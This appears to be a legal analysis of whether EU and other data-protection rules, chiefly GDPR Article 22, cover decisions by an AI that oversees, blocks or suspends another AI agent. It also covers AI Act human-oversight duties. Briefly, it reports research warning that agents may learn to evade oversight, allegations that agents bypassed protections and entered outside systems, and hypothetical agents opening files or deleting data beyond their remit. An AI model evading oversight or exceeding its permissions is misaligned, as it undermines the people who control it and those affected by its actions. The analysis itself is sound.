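The 2025 judgment suggests that the firm is still covered. It cites an earlier case about vehicle information that manufacturers share with other businesses. Under that case, impersonal data can become personal when a company makes them available to someone who can identify the person. The data are then personal for the recipient and, indirectly, for the company. The firm's verdict would fit that description. Since the SCHUFA judgment, the verdict may itself be a decision if the bank draws strongly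 on it.

### Proposals to change the definition

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus would have weakened that argument. According to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026), the Commission proposed that information should not be personal data for an organisation that cannot identify the person by means it is reasonably likely to use. The information also would not become personal merely because a possible later recipient could identify the person. The fraud-detection firm could cite this second provision to argue that the bank's knowledge was irrelevant.

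In February 2026 the European Data Protection Board and the Supervisor objected that this would shrink the GDPR's scope more than the court had. The *National Law Review* article replies that the two bodies did not reflect all of the court's reasoning. On later recipients, though, the vehicle case seems to support the regulators.

The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, instead keeps the present definition of personal data in its negotiating position of 21 October 2026 and adds an Article 25a on when pseudonymised data are personal. An earlier version of that article, numbered 29a and described in an April note from the Council's presidency, moved parts of two recitals on identifiability and pseudonymisation into the binding text. It also called for an opinion from the European Data Protection Board on when pseudonymisation really prevents other organisations from identifying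 people.

Readers disagree about how much Article 25a, which is not yet law, would change. The law firm Lewis Silkin thinks it reflects the 2025 judgment, so that coded data would be personal for the controller and for contractors that process data on its behalf, but not for an independent recipient that could not realistically identify anyone. On that reading, a fraud-detection firm that merely works for the bank would be covered. According to The Paypers, the campaign group noyb warns that user IDs, tracking IDs, internet addresses and even social security numbers would regularly fall outside the GDPR, and that companies would largely decide for themselves whether their data were personal.

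In *Between nuance and caution*, her analysis of the 2025 judgment, the legal scholar Sophie Stalla-Bourdillon warns against a formal definition of personal data that plays down singling out where an organisation profiles people or acts on them. This matters for automated decisions because a program can block the same device every day, and make its owner's life difficult, without knowing the owner's name.

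### Groups and neighbourhoods

Some automated decisions affect a whole area. Suppose a delivery company's software compares districts using only totals for each one, such as orders, failed deliveries and fuel costs, and stops evening deliveries in a district of 600 households. Article 22 does not cover this decision because the totals identify none of the households, although all 600 now have to stay at home in the afternoon to receive their parcels.

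The position changes when the software applies the district's rating to a particular resident. A woman who lives there asks to buy a washing machine in instalments, and the software refuses because of her address. Her address is personal data, and the rating now relates to her because the company is using it to judge her. Although the company's general rule about the district is outside Article 22, the refusal can fall under it if being unable to pay in instalments affects her seriously enough. The size of the group also matters, because if the "district" is a single farmhouse, its rating is a rating of the people who live there.

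Some harms fall on a group without giving any one person grounds to complain. Edwards and Veale (2018), in *Enslaving the Algorithm*, discuss a finding that online adverts offering help with criminal arrests appeared alongside names that sounded black. One such advert may mean little to the person who sees it, but the effect on the group is worrying. Edwards and Veale argue that data protection law deals badly with this because it is built on individual rights. Bias may also be visible only across all of a system's users, so no single complaint will reveal it. They also point to the lack of class actions. This is somewhat less true now, as the collective claim against Uber in the Netherlands shows. Even so, a collective action under Article 22 still needs individuals whom the decisions seriously affected.

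### Decisions based on other people's data

In WP251's credit card example, a customer's limit falls because of how people who live and shop nearby behave. Suppose this customer has always paid on time, but strangers' repayment records cause the limit to drop from 5,000 to 2,000 euros.

Tom is nevertheless the data subject of this decision. The company needed his address and purchases to place him in the group, it used the strangers' records to evaluate him, and the result appears on his account. The strangers are data subjects for other purposes, because the company is processing their records, but they have no rights under Article 22 here, since nobody has cut their limits.

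It would be very odd if using other people's data took a decision outside the article. SCHUFA's scores also rest on how similar people have behaved, so nearly all credit scoring would then fall outside it, and the CJEU has held that credit scoring does not.

Under WP251, Tom can find out which group the company has put him in and dispute it, for instance if it used an old address. His practical difficulty is that he cannot correct the strangers' records. If the address is right and the statistics are accurate, there may be nothing for him to correct, and he has to argue that the group is a poor guide to him. WP251 gives the example of a surgery's computer that places a patient among the people most likely to develop heart disease. The record is not wrong even if the patient stays healthy all their life, but the patient can add a statement to it, based perhaps on a more detailed examination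 elsewhere.

The GDPR does not apply to a decision based on nobody's personal data, even if its effects are serious. Edwards and Veale give the example of a self-driving car, which could kill a pedestrian after processing only information about traffic and road conditions. But if the car's cameras store images from which someone could identify the pedestrian, the software has processed personal data. Other laws, such as those on product liability and road safety, would cover the death in either case.

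### Buildings and shipments

Article 22 requires that a person be subject to the decision and affected by it. A decision about a thing can meet both requirements through its effect on the thing's owner, so the decision need not be about a person in the everyday sense.

In 2007 the Article 29 Working Party used the value of a house to explain when information about an object is personal data. The value is not personal data if someone uses it only to illustrate prices in the district, but it becomes personal data if the tax office uses it to work out how much tax the owner owes.

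Suppose a city's software reads sensors in the walls of a house, classes the building as unsafe and automatically bars anyone from living there. The owner, who lives in the house, can be identified from the land register. Although the decision describes cracks and foundations, it relates to the owner because it removes the owner's legal right to live there. Article 22 very probably covers it, so the city would need a law that authorises the automatic ban and provides safeguards. The issue would not arise if an inspector examined the readings and then imposed the ban.

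If a property company owns the house and rents it to a family, the company has no claim. The family's position is less certain. They have lost their home and the city can find their names in its records, but the software used no information about them and the order was addressed to the company. A narrow reading would protect only people whose data went into the decision. The Nowak test supports a broader reading, since a verdict that determines whether a family keeps its home relates to that family through its effect. The broader reading seems right where the city knows who lives there, but no CJEU ruling confirms it.

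The value of the goods matters little. Customs software might automatically seize a company's container of electronics worth 400,000 euros and a private individual's parcel of prescription medicine worth 90 euros. Nobody can invoke Article 22 over the container if only the company suffers a legal loss. The parcel is addressed to a named person, and the effect on that patient may well be serious enough for Article 22 to apply if the medicine is hard to replace.

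The company's employees might lose their jobs because of the seized container. They are identifiable, at least to their employer, and the harm to them would be real. But the customs software neither evaluated them nor made any decision about them, and the company's managers would decide on any redundancies. If Article 22 covered such indirect effects, almost every large commercial decision by a machine would have data subjects.

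### South Africa's "him, her or it"

Section 71 of South Africa's *Protection of Personal Information Act, 2013* (POPIA) protects companies. A data subject may not be subject to a solely automated decision that results in "legal consequences for him, her or it", or that affects the data subject to a substantial degree. The word "it" covers companies because the act defines personal information to include information about an identifiable, existing juristic person, the South African term for a legal person. Section 71 also refers to "his, her or its credit worthiness".

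Ben's bakery would therefore be in a much better position in Johannesburg than in Lisbon. If a bank's software in Johannesburg refused the company a loan because of its credit score, the company itself could object, and Ben would not have to show that the decision was really about him.

Section 71 still has several conditions, and in one respect it is narrower than the GDPR. The software must process personal information, and the processing must be intended to provide a profile of the person or company, covering matters such as creditworthiness, reliability, location or conduct. The EU's 1995 directive had a similar requirement. A program that rejects every invoice submitted after the 25th of the month does not profile the supplier, so section 71 would not apply even if the supplier lost a lot of money.

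The prohibition does not apply to a decision connected with concluding or performing a contract if the data subject got what it asked for, or if appropriate measures protect its interests. It also does not apply where a law or a code of conduct governs the decision and specifies such measures. For contracts, the organisation must let the data subject make representations, and must explain enough of the underlying logic to make that possible. The section does not expressly guarantee that a human will consider those representations, so a refused company could get an explanation and a chance to argue without having a right to a person's judgment.

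The drafting is also inconsistent, because the duty to explain the logic refers to information relating to "him or her", omitting the earlier "it". Read literally, this might deny companies an explanation. Lawmakers seem unlikely to have intended that, since the same paragraph gives every data subject the chance to make representations, and a company can hardly do so without knowing the logic. Novazi (2025), in *Automated Decision-Making and the Right to an Explanation Under POPIA*, recommends that lawmakers clarify the scope of the prohibition, add an explicit right to an explanation and introduce independent audits.

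An AI system is not a data subject under POPIA, the GDPR or any of the other laws compared earlier. It is not a human being, and South African law does not recognise it as a juristic person. An AI customer-service agent may have a name, an account and years of work records, but those records are personal data only so far as they relate to a person, such as a customer in a conversation. In 2023 the CJEU similarly held that fictitious data used to test an app are not personal data because they relate to no existing natural person. If a bank's software froze the account from which the agent makes payments, the agent could not invoke section 71, but the South African company that owns the account could, provided that the freeze was based on a profile of the company.

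## Does an AI that blocks or shuts down another AI make a decision the rules cover?

An AI agent cannot be a data subject, so when another AI stops it, Article 22 can protect only a person whom the stop affects. Five questions settle whether it does:

1. Does the overseeing AI process personal data?
2. Is its verdict a decision?
3. Did a machine take that decision alone?
4. Whom does the decision concern?
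5. How serious is the effect on that person?

None of the judgments on credit scores, drivers and welfare fraud involved one AI stopping another. The answers to the five questions for an overseeing AI must therefore be inferred from those judgments, the text of the GDPR and regulators' guidance, and a court could disagree with any of the answers.

The second and third questions need some adjusting when one machine checks another. In its draft guidance, the ICO treats a decision as a conclusion that a system reaches by evaluating personal information. A system that only applies a rule set by a human, such as a shop's terminal rejecting a type of card that the owner chose not to accept, makes no decision of its own. On this approach, a filter that stops every payment above 500 pounds makes no decision, but a language model that reads an agent's log and classifies a payment as probable fraud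 does. EU law may draw the line elsewhere. Dutch legislators thought that a standard speeding fine needed an authorisation under Article 22, although the fine follows from a fixed rule.

The ICO does not count the people who designed a system as human involvement in the system's decisions. Spot checks aren't enough either, because they miss some decisions and a reviewer must step in before a decision applies to the person. So if engineers write an overseeing AI's instructions and read a sample of its blocks every Friday, the blocks are still solely automated decisions.

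### A command on a test server

A software company's AI agent tries to delete a database of invented customer records on a test server, and the overseeing AI blocks the command. Article 22 does not apply, because the server holds no personal data and the block concerns a program's command and delays an engineer by only a few minutes.

*Agentic Artificial Intelligence from the Perspective of Data Protection* (2026), by the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD), does not cover agents in organisations that process no personal data. Its example is a group of agents that analyse and cross-check anomalies in stock-market data. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common types of agent by the EU laws they trigger. For coding agents, it lists the AI Act's transparency duties and the Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, but not the GDPR.

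The weakest step is the claim that there are no personal data. The server may hold none, but the record of the block probably contains the engineer's username and the instructions they typed, so the GDPR applies to that record. Article 22 still doesn't apply to the block, because the block affected the engineer so little.

### A paused cooling agent

An agent controls the fans in a data centre. One night it starts turning them down, and the overseeing AI pauses the agent. The pause leaves the fans at their last setting. In the morning the servers overheat and a hospital's appointment system goes offline, so nine hundred patients miss their appointments.

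This pause does far more harm than the block on the test server, but Article 22 does not cover it either. The software processed temperatures and fan speeds, and its decision was not about any patient.

A patient's lawyer could attack this result by arguing that the readings were personal data. In Nowak, a case about a trainee accountant, the CJEU held that information can relate to a person through its effect, and these readings did lead to effects on patients. But the data centre used the readings to run machinery and had no way of knowing who the patients were. If the effects of an outage were enough to make readings personal data, every sensor reading in a power station would be personal data about everyone who uses electricity. The city that bars people from an unsafe house is different because it can identify the owner its order affects.

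A later decision about a person could still qualify. If the data centre's software automatically cut the night technician's pay after the outage, that would be a separate decision about the technician.

### A stopped refund

An online shop's agent is about to refund Lena Vogt 80 euros for a broken coffee grinder. A second AI that oversees the agent compares her order history with known patterns of refund fraud and stops the payment, without anyone at the shop looking at the case.

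The overseeing AI blocked another program's command, but the money was Vogt's and the decision was based on an evaluation of her. It is harder to say whether losing 80 euros is serious enough for the rules to apply. If the shop offered the refund as a goodwill gesture, it almost certainly isn't.

If the shop owed Vogt the money, she could argue that the stop had a legal effect, however small the sum, as Ola's automatic fines did. The shop could correctly reply that she still has a legal right to the refund and can enforce it, but few people sue over the price of a coffee grinder.

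Article 22 therefore probably applies if the shop owed Vogt the refund and the stop is final, but probably not if a member of staff reviews the payment the next day. Nannini and colleagues list the GDPR as relevant to customer-service agents that process refunds, but mention Article 22 only for agents that screen job applicants. This fits the view that most refunds are too small for Article 22 to apply.

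### A suspended account

Omar Haddad, a freelance translator, subscribes to an AI agent. While working on a contract for him, the agent tries to open another customer's files, which Haddad never asked it to do. The provider's overseeing AI suspends his account within a second. He can't reach his translations, a deadline is a day away, and the support team takes five working days to answer appeals.

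The account and the contract are Haddad's, and he is the one locked out, even though the provider could describe the suspension as a security measure against a faulty program. His position resembles that of the drivers in the 2026 Uber case, whose accounts Uber's software switched off before a person looked at them. Haddad's argument is stronger in one respect, because Uber's software reacted to something a driver had apparently done, while the provider's software locked Haddad out for something his agent did.

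Article 22 probably applies, so in the EU the provider needs an exception. Its best argument is that the suspension was necessary for the contract, since no person could have protected the other customer's files within a second. But the regulators read "necessary" strictly, and the provider could have stopped the agent at once, left Haddad's account open, and asked a person to investigate.

The argument is weakest on whether the effect is serious enough. A hobbyist who loses the agent for an hour could not complain, and courts may still overturn the Uber decision, which treated temporary suspensions as serious. If Haddad had subscribed through a limited company, he would also have to show that the decision was about him rather than his company.

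In the UK, the provider would need safeguards such as human review, but not an exception. Mills & Reeve's *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026) concludes from the Uber case that a human must remain available when people feel that automation has treated them unfairly. That is sound advice for a UK provider, but it isn't enough in the EU.

### An overturned loan approval

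A bank's AI approves Sofia Lind's online application for a loan of 12,000 euros. A second AI checks the first one's approvals for errors and signs of fraud. It reverses Lind's approval, and the bank's website shows her a refusal.

Article 22 applies. This is the clearest of the six results because the automatic refusal of an online credit application is the GDPR's own example. The effect on Lind is the same whichever program refused her, even if the bank regards the second AI as internal quality control because it only corrects another program. If she and the bank already had a loan agreement, the reversal could also take away a contractual right.

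The weakest step in arguing that the rules apply is the claim that a machine decided alone. The bank's refusal may involve a human in a meaningful way if a loan officer rereads every reversed file and reinstates some of the approvals, but not if the officer confirms nearly every reversal without much thought. When an outside company runs the second AI, the AI's verdict may itself be the decision under the SCHUFA judgment if the bank draws strongly on it.

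The second AI also changes what the bank has to explain. After the ruling on CK's phone contract, explaining how the first AI assesses income and debts would not be enough, because that AI approved Lind. The bank has to explain why the second AI reversed the approval, so it must be able to reconstruct that AI's reasons.

### An employee who loses access

Daniel Roth is an analyst at an insurance company. Overnight his agent downloads 4,000 client files. The overseeing AI marks his use of the agent as suspicious and cuts his access to the agent, his email and the claims system.

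Flagging someone and cutting them off are separate acts, and the flag alone will often fall outside Article 22. The ICO gives the example of a clocking-in system that flags an employee for repeated lateness. A manager then reviews the data and issues a warning, so the warning has meaningful human involvement. Roth's case would be similar if the security team had investigated before anything happened to him, but the system cut him off first, with no human involved.

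The effect of cutting off Roth's access depends on how long the cut lasts and what follows from it. If a security officer phones him at nine and restores his access by half past, he has lost half an hour. If he spends two weeks at home without pay, or the record leads to disciplinary proceedings, the cut has put him at a serious disadvantage at work and Article 22 probably applies. This uncertainty about the effect is the weakest step in the argument that Article 22 covers the cut.

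An employer relying on an exception must again explain why a narrower measure would not have worked. Pausing only the agent stops the download just as fast as locking Roth out too. Locking him out makes sense if someone may have stolen his password, but not if the only evidence is that his agent collected more files than it needed.

### The six results

| What the overseeing AI does | Personal data | Decision by a machine alone | Person concerned | Serious effect | Does Article 22 apply? | Weakest step |
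|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks a command on a test server | Only in the log | Arguably | Nobody | No | No | Personal data: the log names the engineer |
| Pauses a cooling agent | No | Arguably | Nobody in particular | Can be | No | Personal data: the readings might relate to people through their effect |
| Stops a refund | Yes | Yes, unless it applies a fixed rule or staff review it first | Customer | If the shop owed the money | Sometimes | Effect: the sum is small |
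| Suspends an account | Yes | Yes | Account holder | Usually, if the person needs it for work | Probably | Effect: a suspension may be short |
| Overturns a loan approval | Yes | Yes, unless an officer really reviews it | Applicant | Yes | Yes | Machine alone: an officer may take part |
| Cuts an employee's access | Yes | Yes | Employee | If it is long or costs pay | Sometimes | Effect: access may return quickly |

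### When the person is affected only indirectly

In all six cases the overseeing AI acted on software. Article 22 becomes relevant when an identifiable person bears the consequence, whatever the company calls the act. A provider that records Haddad's suspension as "agent terminated" has still locked him out. A large loss alone does not bring a block within the article, as the cooling agent case shows.

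A company could object that the overseeing AI judges only other software, so its decisions affect people only indirectly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision, and Haddad was arguably not the subject of a decision about his agent's behaviour. The wording gives this objection some support, and without such a limit the article could cover everyone affected by any automated system, however indirectly.

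The SCHUFA judgment is the best answer to the objection. SCHUFA was also one step removed from the refused loan, but the CJEU looked at how its score affected the applicant in practice. In Haddad's case the link between verdict and effect is even more direct, because the suspension follows automatically, with no other company or employee involved.

But SCHUFA's score was an assessment of OQ herself, while the verdict on Haddad's agent is an assessment of a program. OQ also had nobody who could explain the result, whereas Haddad's provider runs the overseeing AI and closes the account, so it can explain both the verdict and the closure. A company could fairly argue that the judgment extends "decision" to earlier steps in a process about a person, but does not make an assessment of a thing a decision about its user.

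The objection seems to fail for the account, the refund and the loan, because in each the system applied its result to a particular person. It is stronger when a stop affects many people in the same way. Suppose an overseeing AI detects a dangerous fault and withdraws one version of an agent from all 50,000 customers. Haddad misses the same deadline, but the software did not evaluate anything about him and treated him like everyone else. Article 22 probably does not apply, for much the same reason that it does not cover a delivery company's decision to drop a whole district. Haddad then has a right in one case and none in the other for the same loss. That is hard to defend from his point of view, but it follows from a rule that protects individuals against decisions about them.

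The Spanish regulator, the AEPD, has at least recognised the problem. According to *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR*, the law firm Freshfields' reading of the regulator's guidance, the AEPD warns that controllers must carefully assess actions that affect people indirectly or through later processes. This duty does not amount to a finding that Article 22 covers those actions.

### What regulators and scholars have said about agents

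Regulators accept that an AI agent can make decisions covered by Article 22, but that many of its actions are not such decisions. The AEPD gives the example of an agent that finds events on the internet and sends employees summaries matching their declared interests, which falls outside the article. The AEPD leaves the controller to decide, as a design choice, how much the agent may do without a person, from only making proposals to acting while a human watches.

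The Spanish and British regulators also want organisations to be able to stop their agents. The AEPD's recommended measures include "circuit breakers", which halt a system automatically. In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO gave systems with no means to monitor or stop activity as an example of poor implementation. It also expects agents to increase automated decision-making. A company that follows this advice will have more automatic stops, and it has to check which of them affect people.

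On 8 October 2026 the ICO issued a call for evidence on AI agents. The 37-page document sets out how the regulator currently reads the law and is not binding (Rijo, 2026, *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*). The answers will inform guidance and a statutory code on AI and automated decisions, which the ICO will take into account when it enforces the law.

According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO expects organisations to assess the whole workflow, because a series of small decisions can together have a significant effect. A human contribution at one point in the chain is not necessarily meaningful. This matters for overseeing AIs, whose individual decisions are often minor. Suppose an agent is preparing someone's application for housing support, and an overseeing AI blocks it from opening a bank statement. The agent submits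 the application without the statement, and another program rejects it as incomplete. The block looks trivial on its own, but the applicant has lost the support without any person making that choice.

The ICO has also contacted some leading AI developers and the UK's AI Security Institute, after allegations that agents had bypassed protections and entered outside systems. Malcolm (2026), the ICO's director for regulatory risk, wrote in a 24 November blog post, *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, that the guidance on agents should appear in spring 2027. The same week, the Global Privacy Assembly, an international body of data protection authorities, adopted a resolution on agents that the ICO had co-sponsored.

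Scholars have mostly approached agents through the EU AI Act. Nannini and colleagues argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, the actions it takes and whose rights those actions affect, and hardly at all on its internal design. They advise starting with an inventory of the agent's actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. This would also be a sensible start for an overseeing AI, since listing the affected people identifies possible Article 22 cases. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) find in *Regulating AI Agents* that the AI Act does not deal adequately with agents that carry personal data between someone's private and professional life, so the GDPR remains the main protection there.

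Legal protection can be weaker outside Europe. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) compares the GDPR with India's data protection act, which makes organisations responsible for what their AI agents do but gives people no right concerning automated decisions. Haddad could not invoke an equivalent of Article 22 under the Indian act.

### Who is the controller when a vendor runs the overseeing AI?

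The shop that stopped Vogt's refund may have bought its overseeing AI as a service from a vendor, in which case Vogt needs to know which of them to complain to.

The shop is normally the controller, because it chose to check refunds and chose the tool. The vendor is then a processor, meaning an organisation that handles personal data on a controller's behalf under a contract. The AEPD classifies a company as a processor when it supplies an entire agent as a service and handles the customer's personal data in doing so. The same reasoning fits a vendor that supplies oversight. A vendor that receives only commands, with nothing linking them to a user, may have no role under data protection law.

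If the vendor uses the shop's refund records to improve its own fraud detector, it is probably a controller for that use because it is pursuing its own purpose. It may also become a controller by deciding how the oversight works. The ICO wants organisations to interpret "controller" broadly, and it regards decisions about permissions and access controls as a sign that an organisation is determining the means of processing. Some developers have told the ICO that they are controllers only for development, maintenance and security, but it did not accept this as conclusive.

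Suppose the vendor's standard product blocks any refund that its model rates as 80% likely to be fraudulent. The shop cannot see or change the threshold, and the vendor applies the same model to 300 shops. The vendor then seems to be more than a processor, because it made the choices that determined the result for Vogt. Its position also seems similar to SCHUFA's. If instead the shop sets the threshold, chooses the data and can switch the blocking off, the shop is clearly in charge.

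For Haddad the answer is simpler. The provider of the agent is the controller for the suspension, because it also runs the overseeing AI and decides when to close accounts. It might still be a processor for the documents that a business customer uploads, so the same company can have both roles in one service.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes the law as treating the agent as the controller's instrument, so an agent that exceeds its instructions doesn't become responsible in the controller's place. Knowing who is responsible for the processing doesn't settle whether the agent had authority for an action or whether anyone can reverse it. Most agents also involve several companies, and *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) points out that legal duties tied to particular roles do not fit neatly onto a workflow that spans them.

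### The logs

An overseeing AI needs records of what the agent did, and often creates its own. These logs can contain personal data even when Article 22 does not apply to the verdict, as in the test server example. The AEPD notes that an agent's logs hold information about its users and the people whose data it handles, and sometimes about people whose data it should never have processed.

The controller therefore needs a lawful ground for the logs, and must tell people about them, keep them secure and delete them when it no longer needs them. The AEPD accepts an organisation's legitimate interests as a ground for cybersecurity processing if the processing really serves that purpose and is necessary and proportionate. An employer that collects logs to catch dangerous commands could not simply reuse them to rank staff by how often their agents trigger a block. The AEPD lists profiling of an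 agent's users as a separate threat.

People can also ask to see their data, which the AEPD says can include the prompts they typed. If each of 50 employees has an agent that takes 400 steps a day, and the company keeps a record of every step for 90 days, it holds 1.8 million entries. One employee's request would cover 36,000 of them, some of which also name colleagues or customers. The AEPD expects systems to be designed with the technical means to handle these requests.

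A controller also needs logs to explain and correct its decisions. The ICO expects organisations to be able to reconstruct what happened when an agent behaves unexpectedly, and it suggests registering each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. If the bank deletes the second AI's records after a day, it can't tell Lind why it refused her loan. Keeping every conversation for years would help the bank answer her, but it would also create detailed files on people who never had a dispute.

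A workable compromise is to keep a full record of verdicts that seriously affected someone for as long as that person can contest them, and to delete routine entries quickly. For the blocked command on the test server, the company could keep the command and the reason for the block but remove the engineer's name. For Haddad's suspension, it would need to keep the agent's steps, the rule the agent broke and the time of the suspension, so that whoever hears his appeal can see whether he or the agent was at fault.

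## Can a second AI take the place of the human reviewer?

Suppose the provider that suspended Omar Haddad's account buys another AI to hear appeals. It reads the agent's log and Haddad's explanation, then upholds the suspension within seconds. It may have read them more carefully than an employee would at the end of a shift, but the suspension is still a solely automated decision because no person took a meaningful part in it.

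The Dutch data protection authority followed up its consultation document, *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), with final guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, human assessors must consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm never received. A company could build a second AI that considers those factors too, which might well improve the decision, but the decision would be just as automated.

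Software cannot supply the safeguards either. A provider that relies on a contract or on consent must give Haddad the right "to obtain human intervention on the part of the controller". Brazil's lawmakers dropped the requirement for a human reviewer from their version of this right in 2019, but the EU has kept it. An AI may still help the reviewer by sorting the log, translating a message or looking for evidence against the suspension. But the reviewer must be able to check the log, because someone who reads only the AI's summary cannot notice what it leaves out.

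Some companies will want the second AI to choose which cases a person sees. If it confirms 85 of 100 suspensions by itself and refers the other 15 to staff, those 85 are still solely automated decisions, even though the company employs human reviewers.

### What the AI Act requires of human overseers

The strictest duties in the AI Act, the EU's 2024 regulation on AI systems, concern systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as ranking job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, and Annex III lists these uses. Others are high-risk because they are part of a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device.

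Under the official text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a high-risk system's design must let "natural persons" oversee it effectively while it is in use. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or puts its name on it, either builds in the necessary measures or specifies what the organisation using the system must do. The measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

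- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

An overseeing AI could help with several of these. It can watch for anomalies at any hour and halt a system faster than a person can, so a provider might well include one among the built-in measures. But it can't replace the people the article requires the provider to equip. The duty concerning automation bias would make little sense if lawmakers had meant the overseer to be software.

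Article 14 is less demanding than Article 22 of the GDPR in one respect, because it requires that people be able to intervene, not that they take part in each decision. Recruitment software with a stop button and a well-trained supervisor who watches the overall results might satisfy Article 14 and still reject an applicant whose file nobody has opened. That rejection would be a solely automated decision, so the employer would need an exception under the GDPR.

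Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance, for example by matching faces on camera footage with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. A second face-matching program would not count as either of them. According to recital 73 of the act, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the two people may work for different organisations, and one may be the person operating the system. The requirement does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. In those fields, a wrong match can lead to someone losing their liberty.

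The act calls an organisation that uses a high-risk system a deployer. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must assign oversight to natural persons with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, unless other laws provide otherwise. Police who search recorded footage with biometric software may not base a decision that harms someone's legal position solely on the software's output.

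These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most of the uses in Annex III, but in July the EU postponed them with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to its preamble, the reasons were late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

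A system already on the market when its date arrives comes under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A bank could buy a credit-scoring system in November 2027 and use it for years without Article 14 applying, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. Until these dates, Article 22 of the GDPR remains the main rule on human involvement for many of the same decisions.

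Companies that want to apply Article 14 to agents also have little official help. Nannini and colleagues noted in April 2026 that the AI Office, the European Commission's unit for enforcing parts of the act, had published no guidance specific to agents by early that year. They also warned that reinforcement learning, which trains a system through rewards, may teach an agent to evade oversight. If so, an agent could learn to evade an AI overseer as well as a human one.

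### Suspending a driver or courier

The clearest requirement that a human make the decision is in the European Union's 2024 Platform Work Directive, which covers people who find work through apps such as Uber's, whether or not they are employees. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate such a person's account or contract, or any other decision that does them equivalent harm, "shall be taken by a human being".

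The directive leaves much less room for a second AI than the GDPR does. Its rule has no exception for contracts or consent, and a company that has suspended an account cannot argue that the effect was too small for the rule to apply. It also cannot suspend first and review later, as Uber did with suspected fraud. If one program detects a suspicious detour and another confirms it, a person must still decide before the driver loses access.

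Platforms must employ enough reviewers with the competence, training and authority to override automated decisions. They may not dismiss or discipline reviewers for doing their job. That protection partly addresses the Spanish regulator's worry about organisations that make work unpleasant for staff who question the machine.

The platform must give the worker written reasons no later than the day the suspension takes effect. The worker can ask for a review, and the platform must reply within two weeks. Data protection authorities enforce the data protection parts of these rules and can impose fines up to the highest GDPR level.

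Such a rule has drawbacks. Suppose a passenger reports at three in the morning that a driver has threatened her. The platform needs someone awake with the power to suspend him, and any delay leaves him free to accept another passenger. A large company can staff a night desk, but a cleaning app with 40 workers may struggle to.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and most missed the deadline. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (444.hu, 2026), a Hungarian news report, lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the only countries that met it. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia have implemented parts of the directive. Unions warn that some of the others plan to weaken their existing labour laws (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*).

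A few days before the deadline, Human Rights Watch (2026) reported in *EU: Act Now on Gig Worker Protections* that eight countries, including Germany, had not published a draft. The European Commission can take late governments to the Court of Justice, which fined Germany 34 million euros in 2025 over a different directive. In the meantime, a courier in Berlin generally can't rely on the directive against a private company, because directives bind states. She has to use Article 22, which has exceptions and covers only decisions with serious effects.

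### How well people catch a machine's mistakes

All these rules rest on the assumption that a person will notice when the machine is wrong. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) questioned that assumption in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (September 2025), a report that draws on experiments and real-world failures.

In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists assessed 50 mammograms with the help of an AI that suggested a rating on a standard scale of suspicion. When the suggestion was wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, even among the experienced ones. They were specialists doing their ordinary work, so they had the competence the law requires.

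Explanations don't reliably solve the problem. In 2021, researchers gave 220 clinicians descriptions of patients and asked them to choose antidepressants. Some descriptions came with a recommendation from a machine-learning system, sometimes with an explanation. The clinicians chose significantly worse when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to follow. The same could happen when an AI that oversees another AI writes a short reason each time it stops the other, since a fluent reason may persuade the reviewer not to check further.

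The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran field experiments with 1,400 professionals on hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from one of two AIs, only one of which was designed to reduce bias, and others received none. Participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and employees tended to put their company's interests before fairness. A reviewer may therefore see that a result is unfair and approve it anyway, and training in how the software works will not fix that.

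An employer's targets can have the same effect. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, compared tax records with the incomes welfare recipients had reported and sent debt notices where the two differed. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy.

An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendation in 95% of cases. As with lenders and credit scores, this agreement does not prove that the officers relied on the software. An auditor would have to check whether they also followed it in the cases it got wrong.

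The EDPS, which does not present its report as legal interpretation, concludes that an organisation should presume a process is automated when people rely heavily on the system's recommendations, and design the oversight accordingly. That seems a sensible precaution. But the report collects examples of oversight going wrong, and the medical findings concern cases in which the advice was bad, so they do not establish whether doctors do better or worse overall with a machine's help. None of these experiments compared human reviewers with a second AI, so they do not directly support replacing one with the other.

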